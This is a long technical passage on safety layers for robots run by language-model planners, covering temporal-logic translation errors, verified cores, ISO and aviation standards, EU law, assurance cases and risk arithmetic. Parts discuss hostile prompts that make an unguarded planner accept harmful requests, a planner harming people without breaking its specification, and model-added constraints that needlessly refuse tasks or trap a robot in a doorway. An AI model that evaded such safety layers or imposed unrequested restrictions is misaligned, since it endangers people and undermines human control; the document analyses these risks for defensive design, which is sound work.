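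The navigation test is closer to what a robot needs, because the model also has to match phrases to coloured regions on a map. Claude Opus 4.7 translated fewer than half of these instructions correctly. The software found a working controller for 97 percent of the correct translations it could handle, and every one of those controllers satisfied its formula.

In Newcomb and Ochoa's results, syntax rarely revealed a mistake. They recorded only two syntax errors, but 23 formulas could be true even when the robot or program violated the requirement, and 32 left out part of the requirement.

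The hardest requirement allowed manual override of an automatic mode except under two named conditions. GPT 5-mini wrote a formula of the form

G((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p)

*a* means that the automatic mode is active, *e* and *h* are the two exceptions, and *p* means that override is permitted. The formula permits override when neither exception applies. When either exception applies, the left side is false and the formula is true whether or not override is permitted, so it leaves out the prohibition on override in that case.

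This mistake matters for robots because people often phrase safety rules as permissions with exceptions, such as "the robot may enter the ward except during visiting hours". A safety layer that enforced a formula with this mistake would let the robot in at any time.

Only 17 percent of first attempts at the override requirement were correct, and four of the six models got it wrong all five times. Newcomb and Ochoa found the same misuse of "if … then" across models. If engineers had compared several models' answers and chosen the most common meaning, they might well have accepted the wrong one.

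Disagreement between formulas is not a reliable warning either. GPT 5.2 had the highest first-attempt accuracy but the least consistent formula structure, partly because it wrote the same meaning in different ways. Engineers would need to check whether the formulas are logically equivalent instead of comparing their text.

Dantas and colleagues report lower accuracy for PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. On one benchmark, most translations had valid syntax, but only 25 to 34 percent had the right meaning. They rate seven of the survey's nine main claims lowest for certainty, so new studies could change such figures substantially.

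In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) describe a translator that runs on the robot. A small model chooses among ready-made answers to questions such as whether the robot must avoid some place. A fixed program then assembles the answers into a formula, so the syntax is always valid. They point out that they can only estimate how often the formula has the intended meaning.

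Restricting the translator to a list of patterns lets designers control which formulas it can produce. If the list contained only "never" rules, the translator could not produce the faulty stove formula. It could still pick the wrong room or fail to detect a prohibition in an instruction.

### Human confirmation and conformal translation

Yang and colleagues rely on an expert to approve every formula before the robot operates. Bayat and colleagues instead ask the user to confirm an English translation of the formula. Fixed rules produce the translation, so it should reflect what the formula means. A language model's explanation of its own formula could repeat the misunderstanding that produced it.

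For the faulty stove rule, the English version would read roughly "always, if the stove is on, then eventually the robot is not in the kitchen". A careful user might notice "eventually". The error in the override formula is harder to catch, because each part of the English version would be right and the user would have to notice that the prohibition is missing. Bayat and colleagues leave the effect of user confirmation to future work. In the capture-the-flag experiment, people judged English versions no more accurately than formulas.

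Confirmation is also impractical when the constraints keep changing. In RoboGuard's trial on a real robot, a constraint to protect a person appeared only after the robot had found that person. If the robot's discoveries add a constraint every 30 seconds and a reviewer needs a minute to check each one, the reviewer falls further and further behind.

In Brunke and colleagues' design, GPT-4o chooses from a fixed list of relationships, and an ordinary program turns each choice into geometry. This would let people approve the relationships in advance. For example, an engineer can check once that "above" covers the right space, though GPT-4o can still apply it to the wrong object.

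*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal prediction to translation. The method uses past errors to determine when the language model's answer is too uncertain and needs human help. Engineers can set a target, such as 95 percent correct translations, and people handle only the uncertain cases.

The target has the same limits as a conformal bound on distance errors, so a robot calibrated on short commands from engineers may do worse with nurses' instructions. The calibration also requires people to write correct reference formulas.

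Even a valid 95 percent may be too low for a set of safety rules. If a robot works under ten rules and the translation errors are independent, the probability that all ten are correct is only about 60 percent, as with the ten doorways. Engineers could calibrate on whole sets of rules, but they would need many such sets. The method also covers only the translation of a given instruction, so even a perfect translator won't supply a rule that nobody asked for, such as one about soup.

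### A fixed core that the model can only restrict

A design with a fixed core limits what a wrong constraint can do. Engineers write and verify a small set of constraints by hand, such as the braking robot's distance rule, and the language model may only add further restrictions. If Â is the set of commands that the core certifies and R is the set that the model's rules allow, the layer accepts a proposal only if it lies in both:

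Â ∩ R

The model's rules, like the planner's suggestions in Wan and colleagues' example, can only shrink Â, so the risk bound for the core specification stays the same. If the model misses a hazard that the core doesn't cover, the robot is no worse off than with the core alone.

The bound holds only if the core works out Â without the language model and the fallback is exempt from the model's rules. To see why the fallback has to be exempt, suppose the braking robot carries soup and its engineers have corrected the distance d to start from the edge of the tray. The language model adds a sensible-looking rule that the robot must not brake harder than 0.5 m/s². At 2 m/s, the robot then needs 4 m to stop instead of 1 m. If someone steps out 1.3 m ahead and the rule also limits emergency braking, the tray hits them at

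√(2² − 2 × 0.5 × 1.3) = √2.7 ≈ 1.64 m/s

Without the added rule, the robot would have stopped 0.3 m away and perhaps spilled some soup.

A speed limit would be a better restriction. At 1 m/s, the robot can stop within 1 m by braking at 0.5 m/s², so it can usually stop gently for a person. If someone appears closer than that, the core can still brake at the full 2 m/s². Designers could therefore let the language model lower speed limits and close off areas, but not limit braking.

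Brunke and colleagues' filter is close to this design. It computes its collision constraints from the shapes of objects, and GPT-4o can only add to them. But the collision constraints and the added position constraints have equal priority in one optimisation program. Suppose a person reaches towards a robot arm holding a cup beside a laptop. The only way to avoid the hand might be to move the cup over the laptop, which an added constraint forbids, so the program would have no solution. A fixed core would let the arm break the laptop rule to protect the hand. The experiments did not test this case, because the objects in them stood still unless the robot moved them.

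Unnecessary restrictions would be common. Four in ten of the constraints GPT-4o proposed in Brunke and colleagues' test were not on the human list. Many of these extra constraints would only make the robot take a longer route or refuse a task, but refusing can be harmful. When Ravichandran and colleagues set up RoboGuard for disaster response, they left out the privacy rule because the robot's main job was to find victims. A language model that restored the rule could keep the robot from looking for victims.

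Standing still can also be dangerous. Suppose the model adds a rule that the robot must not move while anyone is within 2 m, and a fire alarm goes off while the robot is in a doorway. People crowd around the door, so the rule keeps the robot in place, blocking their way out. The distance rule doesn't prevent this, because it treats a stationary robot as safe. Engineers have to prohibit blocking exits in the core specification and give the robot a verified way to clear a doorway that the language model's rules cannot override.

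## What standards and law require of a safety layer

A company that sells a robot with a safety layer is responsible for the robot's brakes and sensors as well as the rule the layer enforces. A safety function is anything a machine does to reduce a risk, such as stopping for a person, and technical standards specify how reliable it must be. European law sets out when the company may assess the function on its own and when an outside assessor must examine it.

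### Failure rates in ISO 13849

ISO 13849-1, the main international standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, assigns each safety function a performance level (PL) based on how often it may fail dangerously.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |

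A dangerous failure leaves the safety function unable to work when needed, but does not by itself cause an accident. At the highest failure rate allowed for PL d, a fleet of 100 robots working eight hours a day would average one such failure about every 3.4 years. The standard also sorts designs into categories. In Category 3, no single fault may disable the function, which usually means two channels that check each other.

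Engineers calculate the failure rate from failure data for the hardware and the share of faults that the system's self-checks catch. Software doesn't wear out, so the standard instead sets rules for how engineers write and test it. Engineers must also write down and validate each safety function, but the failure rate doesn't include the chance that they chose the wrong one. If the braking robot's tray hits someone because the specification measures distance from the base, the collision doesn't count as a failure, because the stop function worked as specified.

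A camera can also miss a person when none of its parts has failed. If its software misses one person in 10,000 and the robot meets ten people an hour, the camera will miss someone once every 1,000 hours on average. That is 1,000 times the upper limit on the dangerous failure rate for PL d.

### Industrial robots under ISO 10218

ISO 10218 applies these levels to industrial robots. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that the previous edition generally required PL d and Category 3 for safety-related control functions. The 2025 edition gives each function its own default. An emergency stop needs PL c. A protective stop, which a device such as a laser scanner can trigger, needs PL d, as does the function that limits a robot to a reduced speed of at most 250 mm/s. Designers of a robot installation may depart from the defaults if they do a more extensive risk assessment.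 Robots too weak to pose a significant hazard usually need only PL b.

KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, an interview from a maker of robot controls, lists alternatives to PL d with Category 3. One is a limit of 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour under the related standard IEC 62061, or about one every 7.7 years for the same fleet of 100 robots.

These levels apply to safety functions, so a language model that only chooses which shelf an arm reaches for does not need one, as long as the protective stop works without it. ISO (2025) excludes healthcare robots, consumer products and service robots in places open to the public, so it does not cover a robot in a home kitchen. The braking robot, a vehicle without an arm, would come under a separate standard for driverless trucks.

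On 7 September 2026, the European Commission listed the 2025 edition as a harmonised standard, according to IBF Solutions. Authorities presume that a robot built to a harmonised standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. But the listing is under the Machinery Directive, and the regulation that replaces it in January 2027 needs its own list of standards. In draft minutes from April 2026, the Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the Commission, described publishing the first list as a priority.

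### A design with "ISO-compliant" in its title

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, describe a camera system that stops a robot when a person comes too close. It uses a language model only at the design stage. The model receives ISO 13849 and an instruction to act as a senior functional safety expert, and it picks out quantities such as the maximum closing speed v_max, the signal delay T_stop and the braking distance d_brake. These go into a rule for the smallest safe distance, which engineers then have to verify:

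d ≥ v_max × T_stop + 1.5 × d_brake

While the robot works, two identical computers each look for people in the camera images and apply the rule. Each computer also monitors the other's power supply and regular signal, so that one can keep protecting people during the roughly 40 seconds the other takes to restart.

The claim about ISO 13849 concerns this hardware and its timing. In tests over 10,000 cycles, the delay from camera to stop signal averaged 35 to 40 ms and never exceeded 58 ms. When Huang and colleagues deliberately introduced faults, the system detected a frozen processor in 2 ms and a drop in power in 38 ms. It took two seconds to detect a sensor fault, because they had set a long threshold to avoid false alarms. These results support the claim that the design can tolerate a single fault, as Category 3 requires, but they don't establish PL d, because the paper gives no rate of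 dangerous failures per hour. Huang and colleagues describe a "path toward" Category 3 and PL d and say they do not claim full certification.

The paper also doesn't report how often the software misses a person. If both computers run the same detector, they will tend to miss the same people, and neither will register a fault. Two further functions, for detecting unusual objects and unusual behaviour, ran on a separate workstation. They averaged 0.68 and 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

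The distance rule has a gap that no failure rate would reveal. The person keeps walking while the robot brakes, and the rule makes no separate allowance for this. Suppose the braking robot used the rule at 2 m/s, with a person walking towards it at 1.5 m/s. With a delay of 58 ms, the rule requires

3.5 × 0.058 + 1.5 × 1 ≈ 1.7 m

The robot and the person are 1.5 m apart when the brakes engage. Half a second later, each has covered 0.75 m and they collide, with the robot still moving at 1 m/s. This could happen even if every component met PL d. The rule may be adequate for a robot that stops in a tenth of a second, since the person could walk only 15 cm in that time.

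### Runtime assurance in aircraft

ISO 13849 deals with single safety functions, whereas the aviation standard ASTM F3269 covers the whole arrangement of monitor, switch and fallback. F3269, titled *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is voluntary and written mainly for unmanned aircraft. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes F3269 and its predecessor as the first certification recommendations for runtime assurance, and runtime assurance as the most likely near-term route to certifying neural controllers.

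The unverified controller in F3269 can be anything that has not gone through accepted aviation design methods. In the standard's example of ground-collision avoidance, the unverified controller is the pilot, even though the pilot is licensed. The components around it must be "assured", meaning there is enough evidence that engineers developed them with the necessary rigour. A safety assessment of the aircraft determines how much rigour is necessary.

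The table sets the requirements in F3269 beside what a failure rate under ISO 13849 includes, for each premise of the safety theorem.

| Premise | Requirement in F3269 | Included in an ISO 13849 failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct specification | The designer defines bounds that keep the aircraft safe | Nothing |
| Valid dynamics model | The designer works out where monitor and fallback are effective, and quantifies delays | Only parts that break |
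| Accurate state estimate | An assured component checks incoming data and reports their accuracy and delay | Broken sensors, but not misread scenes |
| Available fallback | The fallback has an output ready whenever the monitor selects it | Failures of its hardware |
| No path around the layer | The switch passes on exactly one source at a time | Failures of the switch's hardware |

Under F3269, the designer has to vouch for nearly all of this. For every monitor and every fallback, the designer computes the conditions in which engineers can show before flight that it will work. The layer covers only conditions in which both a monitor and a fallback work:

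D_RTA = D_M ∩ D_RF

D_M contains the conditions that at least one monitor covers, and D_RF contains those that at least one fallback covers. The standard treats the aircraft's behaviour as bounded only inside D_RTA, and the designer must ensure that the system is used only there. For the braking robot, this would mean keeping it off any floor on which its brakes have not been tested.

F3269 is meant to let developers upgrade the unverified controller after certification with as few changes to the approval as possible, as Simplex was. The standard advises designers against using a safety layer to make up for a poorly designed controller. Like Wan and colleagues' theorem, it does not cover cases where several layers compete to control the same output.

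The standard does not tell designers how to find the right bounds. Hazard analysis can help, and *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) applies it to a neural controller under runtime assurance. Systems theoretic process analysis looks for hazards in the commands that parts of a system send each other. Such an analysis gives designers a reason for each bound, which a proof that the layer enforces the bounds cannot provide.

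### The Machinery Regulation from January 2027

The European Union's legal requirements for machinery will come from the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023). It applies from 20 January 2027, as the testing company Intertek confirms in *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out*.

Manufacturers can often declare for themselves that a machine complies, but six higher-risk categories of product need assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised for the task. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, one category is safety components that use machine learning to ensure safety functions and whose behaviour is "fully or partially self-evolving". Another is machines with such systems built in. For products on a second, lower-risk list, manufacturers can self-declare only if they fully apply harmonised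 standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025) points out that the term could cover only systems that keep learning after deployment, or any system whose parameters changed during training. Under the first reading, a manufacturer could self-certify a person detector whose weights no longer change. Under the second, nearly every learned detector that triggers a protective stop would need assessment by a notified body. Intertek sells certification services and would gain from the broader reading, but the wording does allow both readings. The Commission is preparing a guide to the Regulation but has so far released only draft chapters, which IBF Solutions warns may change.

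### The AI Act after the 2026 Omnibus

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would have imposed its own requirements on high-risk AI in machinery. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a part of the Act where only a few articles apply directly. The Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, such as those on risk management, human oversight, accuracy and incident reporting. These must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* concludes that manufacturers will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

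The Machinery Regulation could therefore apply for about 18 months without its new AI requirements. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects to the move because workers can be seriously injured or killed if the AI that protects them fails. The Omnibus does require the Commission to keep the level of protection consistent with the AI Act. It also postponed the Act's own rules for AI in regulated products to August 2028, so keeping machinery under those rules would not have closed the gap. In the meantime, self-evolving safety components still need assessment by a notified body.

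### Whether the language model is a safety component

The Omnibus also changed the AI Act's definition of a safety component, which helps determine whether an AI system is high-risk. A component now qualifies if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. According to an introductory recital, systems intended solely for automation, convenience or better performance do not fulfil a safety function.

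These texts do not settle how to classify a language model in a robot, so what follows is an interpretation, not the position of any authority.

A language model that only plans is there to automate work, so it doesn't meet the first condition. Whether it meets the second depends on the safety layer. If the layer blocks every dangerous command, a bad planner endangers nobody. If the planner can bypass the layer, or if the layer relies on the planner's description of a crate as light, a planner failure can injure someone. A manufacturer who wants to keep the planner outside the definition would therefore need evidence for the same premises that the safety theorem assumes.

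A model that writes constraints while the robot is working, as RoboGuard's does, would probably count as a safety component because its purpose is to prevent harm. Under the broad reading of "self-evolving", a notified body would have to assess it. If the assessor treated a missing constraint as a dangerous failure, the model would fall far short of PL d. At RoboGuard's failure rate of 2.3 percent, one hostile prompt an hour would cause an average of 0.023 failures an hour, which is 23,000 times the upper limit for PL d.

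If the model only drafts rules before the robot operates, as in the designs of Huang, Yang and their colleagues, it need not be part of the product. The manufacturer is then responsible for the approved rules, as if an engineer had written them. This avoids the question of how to certify a language model, but it relies on reviewers to notice when a rule doesn't account for the person walking.

The hardest case is a fixed, verified core to which the model can only add restrictions. An added rule against carrying water over a laptop protects property, so it could also count as a safety function. The manufacturer could call the added rules a convenience and rely on the core alone for safety. That would keep the model outside the definition only if a wrong rule could not endanger people or property. A rule that holds the robot in a doorway during a fire could endanger people, unless the core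 and its fallback can override it.

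## What an assurance claim for such a system can state

After testing the braking robot's brakes and sensors and proving its safety layer correct, a manufacturer still has to tell buyers what these results show. Calling the robot "provably safe" would overstate them, because the proof covers only one formula and a mathematical model. An assurance case connects the proof and the tests to a claim that other people can check.

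### Assurance cases, defeaters and residual doubt

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence and explicit assumptions, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The top claim is a statement such as "the robot will not run into people in this warehouse". The writers divide it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly, such as "the brakes deliver at least 1.2 m/s² of deceleration". The top claim should also state a failure rate, as Bloomfield and Rushby require of any assurance. An example is one failure in a million demands (occasions on which the system has to act).

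A defeater is a specific reason why a step in the argument might be wrong. For example, "someone may fit a projecting tray" is a defeater that engineers can answer by measuring distances from the edge of the load, whereas "the robot might be unsafe" is too vague to investigate. If they can't fully answer a defeater, they record what is left as residual doubt, and an assessor decides whether that doubt is acceptable. Assurance 2.0, a recent method for writing assurance cases, makes the search for defeaters a central task, partly because people who write a case tend to look for evidence in its favour.

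Some defeaters lie outside the machine. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that complex systems often fail even though every component works as specified, because the components interact in unexpected ways. Engineers miss such failures when they draw the system's boundary too narrowly. A boundary around the braking robot alone would leave out the cleaner who wets the floor and the technician who fits the tray.

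UL 4600, an American safety standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, requires the developer to write an assurance case for safety. It lists topics the case must address but sets no minimum level of safety for the product. It also requires safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether a claim in the case still holds once the product is in use. For the braking robot, one indicator could be the lowest deceleration in each week's hard stops, with an alarm if it falls below 1.2 m/s².

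### The form of the claim

For a robot with a safety layer, the top claim can take this form:

> Within operating domain D, for time horizon T, if premises P₁ to Pₙ hold, the probability of violating specification φ is at most p, whatever the planner proposes.

For each premise, the manufacturer then adds the evidence that it holds, how someone would detect its failure, and what the system does next.

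The final clause, "whatever the planner proposes", comes from Wan and colleagues' theorem. In Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, the claim takes no assurance "credit" for the planner. The horizon matters because a risk of 0.001 would be excellent over a year but poor over a minute.

The condition "if the premises hold" can make the claim true but almost worthless. A manufacturer could list working brakes, perfect sensors and flawless software as premises and correctly give p as zero, so the buyer also needs to know how likely the premises are to fail.

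### The claim for the braking robot

To fill in the form, the designers have to combine several allowances. Suppose that people may walk towards the robot at up to 1.5 m/s, that the worst permitted floor provides 1.2 m/s² of braking, that a distance reading may be 0.1 m too long, and that the brakes may take 0.15 s to engage. From 2 m/s, the robot needs 1.67 s to stop on that floor. In that time it travels 1.67 m and the person walks 2.5 m. They also approach each other by 0.53 m before the brakes engage. With the 0.3 m margin and the sensor allowance, the layer has to trigger the brakes 5.1 m from the person, which would make the robot useless in a busy aisle. At 1 m/s the distance is only 2.45 m, so the designers choose that speed limit. The claim becomes:

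> This claim covers one eight-hour shift on the level floors of this warehouse, with the lights on and loads of up to 20 kg. If the four premises below hold, the probability that the robot moves during the shift while any part of it or its load is within 0.3 m of a person is at most p, whatever the planner proposes.

| Premise | Evidence | Sign of failure | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| The brakes slow the robot by at least 1.2 m/s² | 3,000 hard stops with the heaviest load on the wettest permitted floor | Actual deceleration falls short of the prediction | The layer lowers the speed limit and calls for a brake inspection |
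| The sensors report everyone within 2.45 m and overstate no distance by more than 0.1 m | 600 shifts under several planners, with a separate laser measuring true distances | A second type of sensor reports a shorter distance | The layer uses the shorter distance, and stops the robot if the disagreement lasts |
| The brakes engage within 0.15 s | 30,000 timed triggers with the processor fully loaded | A separate timer stops receiving the layer's regular signal | The timer's own circuit applies the brakes |
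| Only the layer can command the motors | Inspection of the wiring and software, and attempts to send commands by other routes | A command arrives without the layer's digital signature | The motor controller refuses the command and stops the robot |

The specification has no row because the claim concerns only violations of φ, not whether φ covers the harms people care about.

An assessor can now look for defeaters in each row. A blind corner defeats the second premise, because someone could step out one metre ahead of the robot. The designers have to exclude blind corners from the domain or set a lower speed limit there. The warehouse manager can also see from the table what would invalidate the claim. If the brakes deliver only 1.1 m/s² in a test, the first premise is false and the robot has to slow down. The same test would not clearly refute a claim that the robot is "provably safe",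 since the manufacturer could reply that the theorem is still true.

The third column gives the robot something to monitor. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, recommend taking monitored properties from the assurance case rather than from detailed component requirements, which are often wrong. They describe an Airbus A340 that made an emergency landing at Amsterdam in 2005 because the tanks feeding two of its engines were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumps, and the aircraft used the one that appeared healthier, but that computer could not send out its commands. A separate device could warn of low fuel, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both pump computers had failed. A monitor that checked how fuel was distributed among the tanks could have raised the alarm much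 earlier.

### Adding up the risks

The probability p covers only violations that occur while every premise holds. If the layer calculates its certified set without random sampling, as Wan and colleagues recommend, such a violation requires a mistake in the proof or in the program that carries it out. The total risk of harm also includes failures of the premises and harms that the specification leaves out:

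P(harm) ≤ p + q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + q₄ + s

Here q₁ to q₄ are the probabilities that each of the four premises fails during the shift, and s is the probability that the robot harms someone without violating φ. The failures need not be independent, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Wan and colleagues include perception errors in their risk bound as Γ, whereas this claim includes them in q₂. Either choice is valid if each risk is counted exactly once.

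The next table gives limits that the manufacturer might reach if no test found a failure, assuming the robot makes ten hard stops per shift. Each limit except the one for the wiring is the highest risk consistent with the results at 95 percent confidence.

| Source of risk | Evidence | Limit per shift |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes | 3,000 clean stops: 0.001 per stop | 0.01 |
| Distance readings | 600 clean shifts | 0.005 |
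| Brake timing | 30,000 clean triggers: 0.0001 per stop | 0.001 |
| Bypass | Engineers' judgement after inspection | 0.00001 |
| Harm outside the specification | 60 supervised shifts with no injury | 0.05 |

The limits add up to about 0.066, or roughly one injury every 15 shifts. These tests can't rule out a risk that high, but the true risk may be far lower.

The weakest entry, harm outside the specification, accounts for three-quarters of the total, so even perfect brakes would lower the total only to 0.056. If 100 robots worked one supervised shift a day for 30 days without injuring anyone, that entry would fall to 0.001 and the total to 0.017. The brakes would then be the largest entry, and more brake tests would be the best use of the manufacturer's money.

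Each limit from testing has a 5 percent chance of being too low, so the manufacturer can claim only 80 percent confidence that all four hold. To claim 95 percent confidence in all four, it needs 98.75 percent confidence in each, which takes nearly 50 percent more trials.

### Harm outside the specification

Engineers can't derive s from the theorem, because it contains no information about harms that φ omits. They have to estimate this risk from hazard analysis and operating records, and add it separately.

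This term also makes the claim depend on the planner. A planner that tried to hurt people without breaking the 0.3 m rule could load the robot with soup and drive at them, so that the layer braked hard and the soup splashed them, or it could push over a shelf. The worst-case value of s over all planners may therefore be close to 1, even when p is tiny. The 60 shifts without injury are evidence only about the planner used during them.

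When the manufacturer updates the planner, it can keep the entries for the brakes, timing and wiring if the tests covered the worst conditions the layer permits. It can keep the entry for distance readings if that limit holds for every planner. It has to gather new evidence about harm outside the specification, or restrict the robot's tasks so that fewer such harms are possible. The manufacturer can therefore make a claim about violations of φ that holds whatever the planner proposes, but it has to name the planner version and the tasks in any claim about harm.

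### Risk per decision and risk per shift

Engineers often state perception errors per reading, which makes them look smaller than they are. Suppose that a layer makes ten decisions a second and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of relying on a wrong state estimate. An hour contains 36,000 decisions, so the bound for the hour is

36,000 × 10⁻⁶ = 0.036

For an eight-hour shift it is 0.29. If the risks of individual decisions are added up, each must be below about 1.7 in 100 million to meet the limit of 0.005 per shift.

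The sum can be much higher than the actual risk when errors occur in bursts. A sensor blocked for a minute produces 600 wrong estimates in a row. If errors came only in such bursts, the same average rate of one in a million would mean one burst in about 16,700 hours, and the probability of an error in a given hour would be about 0.00006 instead of 0.036.

Γ in Wan and colleagues' bound covers the whole run at once, so it doesn't require this addition. Statisticians can construct such a guarantee with a confidence sequence, a series of error ranges that, with a stated probability, all contain the true values. The guarantee remains valid even if engineers watch the data as it comes in and decide when to stop.

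Testing whole shifts also avoids the addition. At ten readings a second, 600 shifts contain about 173 million readings, but they count as only 600 trials.

### What 35 trials can show

The same care applies to tests of a language model that writes constraints. In Ravichandran and colleagues' trial on a real robot, hostile prompts made the unguarded planner accept every harmful request, while RoboGuard stopped all 35. If the trials were independent, the highest failure rate consistent with this result at 95 percent confidence is

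1 − 0.05^(1/35) ≈ 0.082

or about 8 percent. Even with a true failure rate of 2.3 percent, as in the simulations, there would be a 44 percent chance of seeing no failures in 35 trials. The hardware result therefore gives little reason to think that RoboGuard works better on a real robot. Ravichandran and colleagues attribute the difference to the harder scenarios they were able to create in simulation.

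The trials weren't independent either, because the 35 requests were five rephrasings of each of seven harmful behaviours. If RoboGuard recognises one request to block an exit, it will probably recognise the other four. In the extreme case where all five rephrasings of a behaviour give the same result, there are effectively only seven trials, and the upper limit rises to 35 percent.

Even that limit applies only to behaviours like the seven tested, which came from an earlier study and were not a random sample of what people might ask. It is also a rate per hostile request. To turn it into a risk per shift, a manufacturer would need to know how often people make such requests, which nobody can know before the robot is in use.

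### A channel that may be perfect

The risk table has no entry for p, the chance of a mistake in the proof or the layer's program. Littlewood and Rushby offer a way to think about p. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software and was required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler.

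If each system failed once in 1,000 demands, that would not justify claiming that they fail together only once in a million. Experiments with separately developed programs have shown that some demands are harder than others, and that programs tend to fail on the same ones. Suppose 1 percent of demands are hard, and each of two programs fails on half of those and none of the rest. Each program then fails on 0.5 percent of all demands, so if their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.0025 percent. But even if chance alone decides which hard demands each program fails on, both fail on a quarter of them, or 0.25 percent of all demands, which is 100 times as many.

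Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by asking how likely it is that the simple channel contains any fault that could ever cause a critical failure. They call a channel without such a fault "perfect". Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect. Then

P(both fail on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B

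Both channels can fail only if A fails on this demand and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby conservatively assume that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. Whether B contains a fault is fixed by its design, and knowing it would not change the probability that A fails on this demand. The probability that A fails can therefore be multiplied by the probability that B is imperfect, even though the two channels' failure probabilities could not be multiplied together.

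This reasoning requires perfection to rule out failure on every demand. A valid proof of correctness is not enough, because the specification it uses may be wrong. The channels must also share almost no equipment. Finally, assessors know neither p_A nor p_B exactly, and a doubt about one may affect their view of the other. If A fails in testing because its developers misunderstood the requirements, B's developers may have misunderstood them too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for causes that defeat both channels at once:

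P(both fail on a demand) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

P_A and P_B are the assessors' best estimates, leaving common causes aside. In a worked case, C is 10⁻⁵, P_A is 10⁻³ and P_B is 10⁻², so the total, C + P_A × P_B, is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving both channels to 10⁻⁴ would reduce their product to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵ because of C. Assessors in Britain commonly reject any figure below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for a single system, on the grounds that some doubt about its basic requirements always remains.

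For a monitor that watches another controller, as a safety layer does, the formula becomes

failure rate ≤ M₁ + F_A × P_B

F_A is the rate at which the controller does something dangerous, and M₁ is the rate of failures caused by equipment that the controller and the safety layer share, such as a camera. If a planner proposed one dangerous command an hour, the layer had a 0.001 chance of being imperfect, and the shared camera caused 0.0001 failures per hour, the limit would be 0.0011 per hour.

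Nobody knows F_A for a language model that takes open-ended instructions. The safe assumption is that the model may always propose something dangerous, so multiplying by F_A doesn't lower the risk figure, which is then P_B itself, apart from common causes. This is a much weaker claim than the product, but unlike a risk per decision, P_B doesn't grow with time. A 1 percent chance that the layer's program contains a fault adds 0.01 to the risk whether the robot works for an hour or for ten years.

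For simple, thoroughly verified software, Littlewood and Rushby consider values of P_B between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible. With the cautious value of 0.01 for p, the braking robot's total rises from 0.066 to 0.076 per shift. If the final tests reveal even one fault, the claim of perfection is false, and Littlewood and Rushby say the whole channel must then be replaced.

### Why learned perception does not qualify

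The braking robot's acceleration limit is one line of arithmetic and could plausibly be perfect, but a neural network that finds people in camera images will almost certainly get some image wrong. If P_B is 1, multiplying by it does not change the result.

Littlewood and Rushby make a similar point about monitors that contain no learned components. In 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from repeated stalls when their main instrument displays temporarily went blank. The aircraft had been rolling at more than 40 degrees a second, a rate that a monitor's designers considered physically implausible. The monitor, working as designed, had treated the readings as a sign of a faulty data connection and reset it.

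They conclude that a monitored property is an internal model of external reality, which may match reality on one demand and not on the next. They therefore measure its quality by reliability, meaning how often it is right, rather than by perfection. An engineer can apply this to the braking robot by assessing the layer's arithmetic separately from its distance readings. The arithmetic may have a small probability of being imperfect. The distance readings have a failure rate, which belongs in q₂ or, if the planner uses the same camera, in M₁.

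Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, relax the requirement from a perfect channel to a "quasi-perfect" one, which fails so rarely that it is perfect for practical purposes. This could help with a simple sensor that has a long record, but probably not with a learned person detector that misses someone once every 1,000 hours.

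### Layered probabilistic contracts

Some researchers want to put probabilities on the planner's side of the system as well. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that no single layer can make a language-model agent safe. Their example is a robot that a caregiver sends to three rooms to check on residents and bring them water.

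A user layer checks the plan against the instruction and the rules before the robot senses its surroundings. It would reject a route through a bathroom with the cameras on. An operational layer then uses the sensors to check that the robot is inside its operating domain, and blocks a visit to a room where a medical procedure is under way. While the robot moves, a functional layer uses tools such as control barrier functions to stop it for a resident in the corridor. The layers have to be separate because each needs information that becomes available at a different time. The user layer runs before there is sensor data to show that a room is closed, and a check that waited for motion data would come too late to keep a forbidden plan from starting.

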